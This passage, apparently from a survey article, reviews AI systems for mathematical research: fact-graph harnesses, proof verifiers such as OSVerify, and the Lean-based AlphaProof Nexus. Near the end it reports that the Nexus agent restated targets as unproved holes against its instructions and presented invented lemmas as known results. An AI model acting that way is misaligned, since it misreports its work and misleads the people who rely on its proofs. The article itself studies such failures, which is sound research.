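Workers use existing facts without proving them again. If the verifier accepts a false lemma, another worker can derive a consequence from it by valid steps, and the verifier has no reason to reject the new proof unless it reexamines the lemma. Workers may even use a false lemma more often than a true one, because it can make a hard claim look easy. Verification errors can also mislead planning. If the verifier wrongly accepts a counterexample, the main agent may abandon a sound route, and that mistake will not appear among the dependencies of the final theorem.

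The number of supporting facts determines how reliable each one has to be. If an accepted fact is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that all n supporting facts are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

| Chance that an accepted fact is wrong | All 4 supporting facts right | All 499 supporting facts right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 61% |
| 1% | 96% | 0.7% |
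| 5% | 81% | almost 0% |

A verifier that wrongly accepts one fact in a hundred would be adequate for a proof with four facts but almost useless for one with 499. The calculation overstates the danger in one respect, since a fact with a flawed proof may still be true and easy to repair. It also assigns every fact the same risk, although a longer proof has more places for an error.

Liu and colleagues report that the verifier almost never accepted a flawed proof. They base this on expert review of finished manuscripts, which examined only a small part of what the verifier had accepted. In the tangent-class project, 629 of the 664 supporting facts are not stated explicitly in the paper. The review therefore cannot establish an error rate for the whole graph.

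An error did spread in another project, on the symmetries of singular points on surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues. Danus relied on a reference that defined "nilpotent" incorrectly. The verifier treats cited literature as correct, so it accepted arguments based on the definition, and the flaw reached the manuscript. After human experts noticed it, Danus revoked 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof from 687 facts, some retained and some added later.

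The graph made the repair easier by showing which results depended on the flaw, but it did not help anyone find the flaw. VALG, a system for research on machine-learning theory, keeps similar records of dependencies and also removes dependent facts after an accepted fact is rejected (*VALG*, 2026). The verifier or a human reader must still find the error. Liu concludes that a system that devotes more resources to generating facts must also devote more to checking them, for instance by switching to a stricter verifier such as OSVerify.

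### Pharos: fewer and harder facts

Pharos keeps the fact graph, the workers and the verifier, but its workers run on GPT-6 Astra and take on larger tasks. A Danus worker spent roughly ten minutes on each small fact, while a Pharos worker spends one to two hours on a harder one. The team removed the outside consultant and the fixed schedule of short rounds. It also allowed substantial numerical computation, within limits, and added helper agents that read literature, explore possible approaches and assess progress. The helpers' reports inform the main agent but cannot be used in a proof.

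The main new structure is the route board, a file in which the main agent records each strategy, or route, along with its status, obstacles and next steps. Pharos starts with techniques from the literature and invents new routes once it has explored those. The main agent reviews the board as results come in, stops routes that have stalled and reassigns their workers. Each worker sees only the briefing for its own route.

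*Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (Guo and Xie, 2026) describes the best-documented run. A rational curve is one whose points can be given by ratios of polynomials in a single parameter, such as a line or a circle. For a curve inside a smooth space defined by polynomial equations, a 1986 theorem of Miyaoka and Mori gives a condition under which every point of the curve also lies on a rational curve. The classical proof relies on number systems in which some prime number equals zero, and Pharos found a proof that does not use them.

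The run took 19 hours and 57 minutes, with seven workers and no human input beyond the problem. Pharos opened seven routes, divided them into 30 sub-routes and accumulated 273 facts, only four of which support the final theorem.

| Fact | Contribution to the proof | Uses | Time accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Extends a suitable polynomial map to a surface made up of rational curves | None | 1 h 27 min |
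| B | Obtains a rational curve through each point of the original curve | A | 5 h 42 min |
| C | Constructs the required polynomial map from the theorem's hypothesis | None | 19 h 46 min |
| D | Combines B and C to prove the theorem | B and C | 19 h 57 min |

The dependencies show how the shared graph let workers use each other's results. A worker on one route proved A, a worker on another route used A to prove B, and the final proof on the first route used B. With separate loops, the last worker would have had to prove B again.

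The verifier rejected 97 of 382 submissions, or about 25%. The team also revoked one accepted fact because its proof contained a quantifier error, and Pharos later proved that fact by another argument. One known error among 274 accepted facts is a rate of about 0.4%. This is a minimum, because other errors may remain among the facts that the final proof does not use. The theorem relies on only four supporting facts, so this error rate would rarely damage it. Its correctness also does not depend on Pharos's verifier, because Guo and Xie checked and rewrote the argument, and a separate system of agents formalized the theorem and its key intermediate results in Lean, at a cost of almost $50,000.

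The search's progress was hard to judge from outside. After about nineteen hours, Guo and Xie read a progress report and suggested stopping, because Pharos was proposing approaches that they had already found unsuccessful. They believed Pharos had their notes on these failures, but the team had accidentally left the notes out. The team's rule was to continue while Pharos still had a promising direction, and Pharos found the proof about an hour later.

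A second run, this time with the experts' suggestions, reached essentially the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, with 118 facts, four of which again supported the theorem. None of the suggested directions became part of the proof. Within the first hour, Pharos had found counterexamples showing where each one breaks down, and these failures helped it identify the remaining obstacle. This suggests that a record of failed approaches can be useful even when none of them is used in the proof. But with only one run under each condition, some or all of the difference in time could be due to chance.

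### Comparisons with the base models

Liu and the papers on the three systems report several cases where a harness succeeded and a model queried through its web interface failed.

| Problem | Model without the harness | Result with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Cocharacters | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: proof with one citation error, 44 minutes |
| Roots of certain matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished after two prompts | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample, 4 h 59 min |
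| Matroid tangent classes | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Rethlas: 0 of 3 runs; Danus: solution in about 5 days |
| Rational curves | GPT-6 Astra Pro: no solution, despite expert guidance | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: proof in about 20 hours |

These results are substantial but are weak evidence about how much a harness adds on a typical problem. The developers and their collaborators chose most of the problems and ran most of the tests, and Liu describes the notes as biased toward his own work. The selection also favored the harnesses, as it did when Aletheia was compared with Deep Think, because Cheng had told Liu that GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove the tangent-class results before they decided to try the other systems.

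Most rows compare a single run of the harness with a single conversation or a few prompts. Danus also had far more computing time than Rethlas. Seven Danus workers running for 50 hours could provide up to 350 worker-hours. Liu says a Rethlas run typically takes one to five hours, so three typical runs would take at most 15. Danus may have won partly because it searched for longer, possibly using more than twenty times as many worker-hours.

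The tangent-class test is still the closest of these to a controlled comparison, since Rethlas and Danus used the same models for their workers and verifier. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in outcome to the orchestration, but Danus also used more computation and had Claude Opus 4.8 as a planner and GPT-5.5 Pro as an adviser. A stronger test would give several independent Rethlas runs the same total computation and advice as Danus, but no shared graph.

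In five of the six Danus case studies, experts supplied mathematical input beyond the problem itself, although in some cases they only corrected a finished manuscript. In the sixth, Danus worked without such input and took about ninety minutes to prove a conjecture about how fast a sequence of numbers grows. In another project, Danus split a problem into five classes and solved three, but made no progress on the other two until an expert suggested a method. Liu and colleagues conclude that more workers and longer runs help when the system can find a workable approach by searching. When the solution needs an idea that none of the models proposes, the workers keep accumulating shallow results.

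The matroid polynomials show a different limit. Rethlas disproved the conjecture it was given, that all the roots of these polynomials are real, but it did not connect its counterexample to a second conjecture. Mathematicians made that connection when they turned the counterexample into a general method and refuted the second conjecture as well.

The comparisons mainly measure how many problems were solved. They do not establish how often an accepted proof is correct, because nobody has published results for these systems on a fixed set of problems with every failure included. In First Proof's independent tests, which used fixed sets, other harnesses had mixed results compared with single queries.

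### Which parts of a harness last

Liu distinguishes parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses from parts that organize work and context. The first group includes step-by-step instructions for routine reasoning and tricks for retrieving information, which may be unnecessary with a stronger model. The second includes separate roles and a limited context for each agent, and their value depends less obviously on the model's ability.

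The change from Danus to Pharos supports part of this view. Liu reports that Danus limits stronger models and recommends it mainly for weaker or open-source ones. Splitting a proof into small steps helps a model that cannot reliably manage long arguments, but it can prevent a better model from developing a larger idea. Pharos keeps the fact graph but puts far more into each node. The median Pharos fact has a statement of about 660 words and a proof of about 2,200.

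If models keep improving, this trend could make the graph less important for storing the final proof. A model that could prove the whole rational-curve theorem in one attempt would need only one fact, and the verified part of the system would again resemble Rethlas. Notes on failed routes could still save time during the search. Feng and colleagues left open why a fresh verifier helps now, so it is unclear whether one would still help such a model.

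Liu also argues that some harness will always be necessary when a task exceeds the context window. That is a good argument for external memory, but not necessarily for a harness built for mathematics. General coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code already keep files, summarize old context and run subagents in parallel, and Pharos itself runs on Codex. The published comparisons used web interfaces, so they did not test these agents on their own. A more informative experiment would give GPT-6 Astra in ordinary Codex the same problems, literature tools and token budget as Pharos, run each system several times, and have experts grade every proof that either system accepts.

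## OSVerify: searching for errors and confirming them separately

One false fact can undermine everything that Danus or Pharos builds on it, so a system that generates hundreds of facts needs a strict verifier. OSVerify, an open-source verifier from a group at Stanford University, appeared in October 2026. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for problems where human experts make the final judgment. Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, so a verifier that rejects one may lose a discovery. But every invalid proof that passes takes up an expert's time. In what the team calls one-sided verification, they therefore limit the share of valid proofs that the verifier rejects, for example to 5%, and try to catch as many invalid proofs as possible within that limit.

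### What a verifier saves its readers

Suppose experts read every proof that passes. If p is the share of candidates that are valid, TNR the catch rate and FNR the false-rejection rate, the number of proofs they read for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

The 1 counts the valid proof itself, and the fraction is the number of invalid proofs accepted for each valid one. The whole expression is the reciprocal of the share of accepted proofs that are valid, so reading five accepted proofs per valid one means 20% of them are valid.

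The table applies the formula to catch rates that the team measured with gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model, on solutions to First Proof's problems. In voting, the model gives 16 separate verdicts on the whole proof, and the system rejects the proof if enough of them are negative. Each of the three verifiers has an assumed false-rejection rate of 5%.

| Verifier | Catch rate | Proofs read per valid one, p = 10% | Proofs read per valid one, p = 1% |
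|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 | 100 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 7.1 | 68 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 5.0 | 45 |
| OSVerify, trained version | 62.3% | 4.6 | 40 |

If one candidate proof in ten is valid, OSVerify would save a reader about 30% of the work that remains after voting. The reader still could not trust an accepted proof without checking it, because four out of five would be wrong.

### Why more votes stop helping

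Majority voting rejects a proof if more than half the verdicts are negative. Pessimistic voting rejects it if any verdict is negative, and optimistic voting only if all are. Huang and Yang's loop uses pessimistic voting, since a proof must pass all five checks.

Pessimistic voting rejects more valid proofs as the number of votes grows. In the Stanford tests on Putnam and First Proof problems, it could not keep false rejections to 10% with 16 votes, whichever of the two base models was used. Optimistic voting kept false rejections within the 5% limit, but with gpt-oss-120b it caught only 20% of the invalid Putnam proofs and 30% of the invalid First Proof ones.

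The voting method in the table avoids both extremes by choosing the threshold that catches the most invalid proofs within the limit. Even so, Nie and colleagues found that increasing the number of votes from 16 to 64 did not help. The catch rate fell from 41.4% to 39.7% on the Putnam proofs and stayed at 35.6% on the First Proof ones.

More votes give a better estimate of how often the model rejects a particular proof, but they don't change that rate. Suppose the model rejects a valid but unusual proof 60% of the time, and an invalid proof with a well-hidden flaw 40% of the time. A thousand votes would estimate both rates closely, but any threshold that rejected the invalid proof would also reject the valid one.

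Adding other models helps only if they fail on different proofs. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find faults in promising arguments. Their objections often save time, but Idrissi does not treat their agreement as decisive, because the models' errors are not independent.

### How OSVerify checks a proof

OSVerify prompts the model to assess specific objections to a proof instead of giving a verdict on the whole proof. Nie and colleagues expected this to be easier for the model. Similarly, the models Tyen and colleagues tested could correct an error once they were given its location.

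An agent called the proposer searches for possible errors. It splits the proof in two at a suitable boundary and then splits each part again, unless a part is too small to divide. This gives up to seven overlapping passages: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters. The proposer examines each passage in a separate call, which also includes the problem and the full proof because a step can look unjustified when the assumptions behind it are in another passage.

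For each possible error, the proposer must identify the faulty text, explain why it fails and show how the failure affects the conclusion. Its prompt excludes typos and routine algebra that a competent reader could fill in, but covers missing arguments that the rest of the proof depends on and that standard methods would not supply. Any fragment of a proof would look unfinished, so only the call that examines the whole proof may object that the task is incomplete, for example because the proof gives an upper bound without showing that it is the best possible.

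The proposer should find as many serious errors as possible, so it will also raise some false objections. A second agent, the validator, receives one proposed error at a time, together with the problem and the full proof. It classifies the error as not real, minor or substantial (serious enough to invalidate the proof). It does this 16 times for each error, and the share of "substantial" verdicts is the error's score. The proof's score is the highest score among its proposed errors, and OSVerify rejects the proof if that score reaches a threshold. For example, if three proposed errors receive 2, 5 and 15 "substantial" verdicts, the proof's score is 15 out of 16.

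Using the highest score makes sense because one fatal error invalidates a proof. But it makes false rejections more likely when the proposer raises many objections, as may happen with a long paper. If the proposer raises 20 false objections to a valid proof and the validator confirms each with probability 1%, independently, OSVerify will reject the proof about 18% of the time.

An experiment on First Proof solutions supports separating the search for errors from their confirmation. gpt-oss-120b scored an item that deserved rejection above one that did not 68% of the time when the items were whole proofs, and 90% of the time when they were proposed errors. The comparison is not quite even, because people judged the proofs but GPT-6 Astra judged which proposed errors were substantial, so some of the improvement could reflect agreement between models. The 90% figure also doesn't account for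 errors that the proposer never raised.

### Training the validator

The team used reinforcement learning to train a version of the validator based on gpt-oss-120b. They assembled 1,687 examples, each with a problem, a solution and a proposed error. Examples with valid solutions were easy to label, because no proposed error could be substantial. Those with invalid solutions needed more care, because the proposed error may be mistaken even when the solution is wrong.

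To label these objections, the team gave the untrained validator the reference solution and any grading guidelines. The validator judged each objection five times, and the team kept it as a substantial error if at least three verdicts agreed. They discarded the other objections to invalid solutions. They also removed examples from either group that the untrained validator got right all five times without the reference.

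In training, the validator judged each example eight times without seeing the reference solution. A correct verdict received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. For an error that was not substantial, either "not real" or "minor" counted as correct. The training method, GRPO, raises the probability of verdicts that score above the average for their group of eight. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that example in that step.

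When the team trained on objections to invalid solutions without first checking those objections, the final catch rate was 4.8 percentage points lower on the Putnam proofs and 2.3 points lower on the First Proof ones.

### Results on three test sets

The team chose weak base models, gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to imitate a situation in which the problems exceed a model's abilities. The verifiers received no reference solutions and could not use Lean.

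| Test set | Contents | Invalid proofs | Valid proofs | False rejections allowed by the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | Official solutions and wrong answers from models | 58 | 50 | 2 |
| Hard2Verify | Model solutions to contest problems | 163 | 37 | 1 |
| FirstProof-Eval | Human and model solutions to First Proof's first 20 problems | 59 | 35 | 1 |

The next table gives each method's catch rate, in percent, within the 5% limit. A zero means that the method rejected too many valid proofs and could stay within the limit only by accepting every proof.

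| Base model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one verdict | 0 | 54.4 ± 2.0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 38.4 ± 3.9 | 69.2 ± 3.6 | 35.9 ± 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4 ± 14.3 | 84.7 ± 0.6 | 58.0 ± 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6 ± 1.7 | 83.2 ± 0.7 | 62.3 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, one verdict | 0 | 66.3 ± 1.8 | 0 |
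| GPT-5 mini, 16 votes | 58.1 ± 4.4 | 82.9 ± 1.2 | 42.6 ± 1.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9 ± 1.6 | 85.7 ± 0.3 | 60.0 ± 9.1 |

With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify accepted 46% fewer invalid proofs than voting, averaged over the three sets. The reduction was about 50% on the contest problems but only 34% on the First Proof solutions, which are closest to research.

Training the validator helped on two of the sets. It did not help on Hard2Verify, because the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the serious errors it received. The proposer missed the errors in the remaining invalid proofs, so the validator never received them.

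OSVerify needs many more model calls than a single verdict does. On Hard2Verify, it used about 187,000 tokens per proof, roughly half of them for the validator. But it still outperformed voting when both used the same number of tokens. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, voting caught 41% of the invalid proofs, OSVerify caught 86%, and the trained version caught 95%.

### How far to trust the 5% limit

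The ± figures are standard deviations over 2,000 random redraws of the models' verdicts on the same proofs. They don't measure the larger uncertainty from the choice of proofs. On FirstProof-Eval, the 5% limit allows one false rejection among the 35 valid proofs. A verifier that rejected 13% of valid proofs in the long run would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting at most one of them.

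The team also chose each threshold using the valid proofs in the test set, which makes the limit easier to meet. To check the effect, they set thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam proofs and applied them to Putnam100. With a 5% limit, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b still performed well, rejecting 2 of the 50 valid proofs and catching 45 of the 58 invalid ones. Voting caught none, because at least two of the 100 valid proofs had received 16 negative verdicts out of 16, which left no usable threshold. The team did no similar check for research proofs. Someone working on an open problem has few valid proofs to set a threshold with, and would have to use one from easier mathematics.

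Putnam100 may also be easier than it looks. All its valid proofs are official solutions and all its invalid ones come from language models, so a verifier could score better by detecting differences in style. The invalid set also contains only proofs that GPT-5.5 marked as wrong after comparing them with the official solutions, so it leaves out any invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 missed in that comparison.

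A few wrong labels can matter a great deal when the limit allows only one or two false rejections. Nie and colleagues reexamined Hard2Verify and changed five of its 42 "valid" labels to "invalid", and a human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five relabeled proofs concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It included the false claim that every cut must run all the way across the large rectangle. A square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically, is a counterexample.

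### Errors in research papers

For research papers, the team used stronger base models. Liu, a co-author of the OSVerify paper, says the test on 11 OpenAI preprints used GPT-6 Astra. The preprints were among 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released, three of which it withdrew within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Each of the 11 claimed to solve a central problem in its field, and OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

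Neither Nie and colleagues nor Liu reports how many other objections OSVerify raised to these papers, or how many of them the experts dismissed. An author would find one real mistake useful in a list of three objections, but might not think a list of fifty worth reading to find it. The false-rejection rate is also unknown, because every paper in the sample contained a mistake. Measuring it would require running OSVerify on comparable papers that experts had found to be correct.

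Because the main conclusions survived, whether rejecting these 11 papers counts as a false rejection may depend on how OSVerify is used. In a loop, rejecting a flawed but repairable proof is the right decision, because the reviser can then fix it. If OSVerify instead decided which papers an expert would read, rejecting these 11 could have hidden 11 important results, which is the kind of loss that limiting false rejections was meant to prevent.

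Another case is better evidence that the method adds something to its base model. Liu and two colleagues had written an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of AI review, using models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that human readers had also missed, and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. This is a single error in a paper by one of OSVerify's developers, so it can't establish how often OSVerify outperforms ordinary reviews.

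Liu also describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer posed in 2022. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex raised no objections. However, OSVerify found another error that again invalidated the proof.

OSVerify can also replace the verifier inside Rethlas. With this change, Rethlas proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects number theory and geometry, and experts confirmed the proofs. Nie and colleagues do not say whether Rethlas could have proved them with its usual verifier, or how many wrong proofs OSVerify accepted on other problems.

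### Requiring a justification for every step

OSVerify passes a proof unless it confirms an error, whereas the step-level verifier in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* passes a proof only after justifying every step.

The agent divides the proof into steps and marks each one as open. It then tries to expand each step into a more detailed argument with the same conclusion. The expansion must distinguish between statements from the proof itself, outside results and routine background. An outside result needs either its own proof or a precise citation. If the expansion succeeds, the agent marks the step as verified.

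The agent can mark a step as flawed only if it finds a specific error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. Failing to expand the step is not enough. The agent then reconsiders the objection and reopens the step if the problem is one of wording or convention. The system rejects a proof if it confirms a flaw or if it resumes work five times in a row without progress.

On 21 solutions to First Proof problems that experts had judged, the system rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. An ordinary check of the whole proof caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a careful, formal style.

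Ten invalid proofs are too few to show that no invalid proof would pass. A verifier that missed a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The false-rejection rate of 27% is also far above OSVerify's limit. The false rejections came mainly from conventions that specialists leave unstated, such as the one about Lie groups in First Proof's Problem 7. Some rejections of this kind would be acceptable if the system were the verifier in a loop, because the reviser can write the convention into the proof, but a system used as a filter would discard valid work.

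### Rewriting the proof before checking it

Pseudo-formalization is another way to make a proof easier to check. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as a set of short modules in ordinary language. Each module contains its premises, conclusion and argument, and lists the earlier modules it uses. A verifier then checks one module at a time, assuming the modules it depends on are correct. A final model call picks out the reported faults that matter.

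In one olympiad solution, an earlier result showed that a set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} shows that the inference fails. The verifier caught the error once the rewriting had placed the earlier result next to the lemma's argument.

Checking modules separately keeps each call short however long the proof is. But every check then depends on the rewriting, which may repair or distort the argument without anyone noticing. An optional step compares the rewritten proof with the original and corrects discrepancies. OSVerify avoids this risk by leaving the proof unchanged, but its calls get longer as the proof does.

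Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to test the method on 16 First Proof solutions whose referees agreed. In a single run, it found 66% of the 24 errors the referees had identified, compared with 54% for a direct check of the whole proof. About 77% of its objections matched a referee's, compared with 76% for the direct check. With repeated runs, the method found 71% of the errors, while the direct check hardly improved, much like the voting baseline in the OSVerify tests. These figures count individual errors, so they don't measure how many flawed proofs the method caught. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, too few to measure how often the method rejects correct proofs.

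Pseudo-formalization and OSVerify can also work together. On Hard2Verify, with gpt-oss-120b and the 5% limit, pseudo-formalization caught 89.6% of the invalid proofs with voting, and 94.4% when OSVerify's validator judged its objections. OSVerify's own proposer reached 84.7%, so searching the rewritten proof for errors seems to have worked better on this set.

### Checking published papers

AI checks of human-written papers used to produce mostly false alarms. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published scientific papers with 91 known errors. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of any model's objections matched a known error.

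Error detection has improved greatly since then. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report that the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors in policy evaluation papers, while models in July 2026 found 99%. Errors in mathematics may be harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Pseudo-formalization and direct checking each missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini. Both methods also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, although some of these may have been real errors that the authors never reported.

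Even a checker that misses many errors can be useful if its objections are easy to confirm. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. Castillo-Ramirez points out that if the AI reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and explains why, verifying this takes a few minutes, while checking every proof in a paper could take weeks. The number of errors the AI missed in the other papers is unknown.

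A larger study by the benchmarking project MathArena used GPT-6.1 Sol to search for counterexamples to the main theorems of arXiv papers. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the study reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026, and minor ones in another 30%. In 137 papers from August and September 2026, the rates were 1.5% and 16%. A search for counterexamples would miss a broken proof of a true theorem.

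The decline is probably because more authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. But AI also wrote parts of the newer papers, and models may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments. If so, the newer papers could contain more errors than the study suggests, and a loop where models both write and check proofs would have the same weakness.

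## AlphaProof Nexus: a proof assistant as the checker

The verifiers discussed so far are language models that read prose, and each passes some invalid proofs or rejects some valid ones. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean and uses Lean's compiler as the verifier. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) tests the system on hundreds of open problems.

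With Lean, the chance f that an invalid proof passes is close to zero, so nearly all accepted proofs are valid, even if the generator almost never writes a valid one. Retrying is also safe, because if the model makes twenty attempts at a problem it cannot solve, Lean rejects them all.

Requiring a Lean proof also lowers s, the chance that a valid argument passes. A correct idea fails if the model cannot express it in Lean, for example because it relies on a theorem missing from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. A loop with Lean therefore replaces wrong answers with abstentions, but it also loses some answers that would have been right. Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the question someone meant to ask.

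### One cycle, from hole to proof

The agent starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has the word `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean accepts `sorry` as a placeholder, so a file can compile while parts of the proof are still missing. Here is a toy example:

```
theorem target (x : ℝ) : 2 * x ≤ x ^ 2 + 1 := by
  sorry
```

The first line states that 2x ≤ x² + 1 for every real number x. Suppose the model replaces `sorry` with `linarith`, a command that searches for a proof by linear arithmetic. The compiler returns an error:

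```
linarith failed to find a contradiction
```

The command assumes the opposite of the goal and tries to derive a contradiction, but it treats x² as an unknown with no connection to x. The model needs to supply a fact about squares. It can first write a sketch that leaves this fact as a hole:

```
theorem target (x : ℝ) : 2 * x ≤ x ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 := by sorry
  nlinarith [h]
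```

Lean compiles this version, which confirms that the theorem follows if (x − 1)² is never negative, since (x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1. The model then completes the proof by replacing the remaining `sorry` with `exact sq_nonneg (x - 1)`, which applies a Mathlib theorem about squares.

The basic agent in Nexus repeats this cycle on much harder problems. It consists of several independent subagents that run on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each turn, a subagent reasons about the problem and edits the file, and Lean's error message guides the next turn. A series of turns makes up an episode. If holes remain when the episode ends, the subagent adds a comment to the file about what it has learned, and the next episode starts from there.

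Markers in the file show which parts the agent may change. In many problems, the agent can choose whether to prove or refute the conjecture. Once no holes remain, a validator confirms that the proof compiles and that the agent has not tampered with the statement.

### What the fuller agents add

One extension lets the subagents call AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean. A subagent sends it a hole, and AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. A disproof shows the subagent that its current plan depends on a false claim.

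Another extension keeps sketches in a shared database so that subagents can build on one another's work. Lean cannot rank unfinished sketches, since it treats a sketch with one easy hole the same as one with a hopeless hole. So a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, as in chess, and uses them to choose which sketches to develop. A bad rating can waste computation, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

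The full agent combines both extensions. Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate its work with Erdős Problem 125. Let A be the set of non-negative integers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the corresponding set in base 4. The problem, open since 1996, is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up a positive share of the integers, measured by lower density (defined below).

The subagent decided the answer was no and divided the proof into lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of the first four but failed on the one that contained the main difficulty. The subagent then split that lemma into smaller claims. One was that some power of 3 is close to a power of 4 at arbitrarily large scales, and another was that the set of sums has gaps at those scales. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all the remaining claims.

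### Nine Erdős problems and 44 sequence conjectures

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 open Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by then. It settled nine (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars each, and gave no answer on the other 344. By comparison, Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems and returned 137 flawed solutions. The two runs used different models and sets of problems, but the formal approach saved experts from reading many wrong proofs.

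According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine statements belong to seven numbered problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those problems. It settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138, so both remain open. Whether it resolved Problem 741 depends on what one of the problem's terms means.

The figure of a few hundred dollars also excludes failed attempts. If each failed attempt had cost as much as a success, the cost per settled statement would be about 39 times as high. The true ratio may be higher, because the agent could run up to 3,000 episodes on a problem before giving up.

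In the best sketches from a sample of the failures, the team found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into a single hole that restated the target in slightly different words, even when its prompt told it not to. It also left holes for invented lemmas that it described as known results. Proofs in prose have the same faults, which a reader may miss, but in Lean each one remains a visible hole and the proof does not pass.

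The full agent also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and proved 44 of them. Gemini had translated the conjectures into Lean. To catch translation errors, the agent first had to prove that each sequence's formal definition gives the right first terms. This test can reveal errors such as a definition that starts at the wrong index, but it does not check whether the conjecture about the sequence was translated correctly.

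To test what the extensions contributed, the team ran the basic agent on the nine Erdős statements, and it solved all of them. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138, which were among the hardest, but cost about twice as much on the others. The test used only statements the full agent had already solved, which should have favored the full agent. AlphaProof alone and the basic agent with smaller models solved none of the nine, so the strength of the base model mattered more than the extensions.

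### How quickly these results dated

In *OEIS Open*, a paper from August, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general models in a simple loop. The models had one attempt and a $50 budget per conjecture. They could run shell commands, edit files and check how much of the budget remained.

| System | Base model | Conjectures settled | Average cost per settled conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
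| AlphaProof Nexus, full agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | roughly $10 |
| Simple loop | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| Simple loop | GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Simple loop | Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |

Part of the gain comes from newer models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 appeared two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of it may come from faulty translations. Human reviewers found that the formal statements of the 44 conjectures Nexus settled were correct, but Adamczewski used the statements without reviewing them. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a message announcing the results, Adamczewski says that most are probably fine but asks readers to check before relying on one.

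Adamczewski also tested models on a random sample of 100 conjectures with a budget of $200 per conjecture, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, settled 44. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate harness with subagents and persistent memory made a difference. The share settled rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Most of these conjectures have probably received little attention from mathematicians, so the results are better evidence about cost and reliability than about mathematical depth.

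A fairer test of the harness keeps the model fixed. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) did this in *h1*, using the same language model as Nexus on five of the open Erdős problems. Their system, h1, lets the model reason and edit a Lean file until it submits a proof. If an external validator rejects the proof, the model summarizes its progress and what it learned from the failure, then continues with this shorter context. h1 does not prescribe a plan or a division into lemmas. It gave a better combination of success rate and cost than the full Nexus agent.

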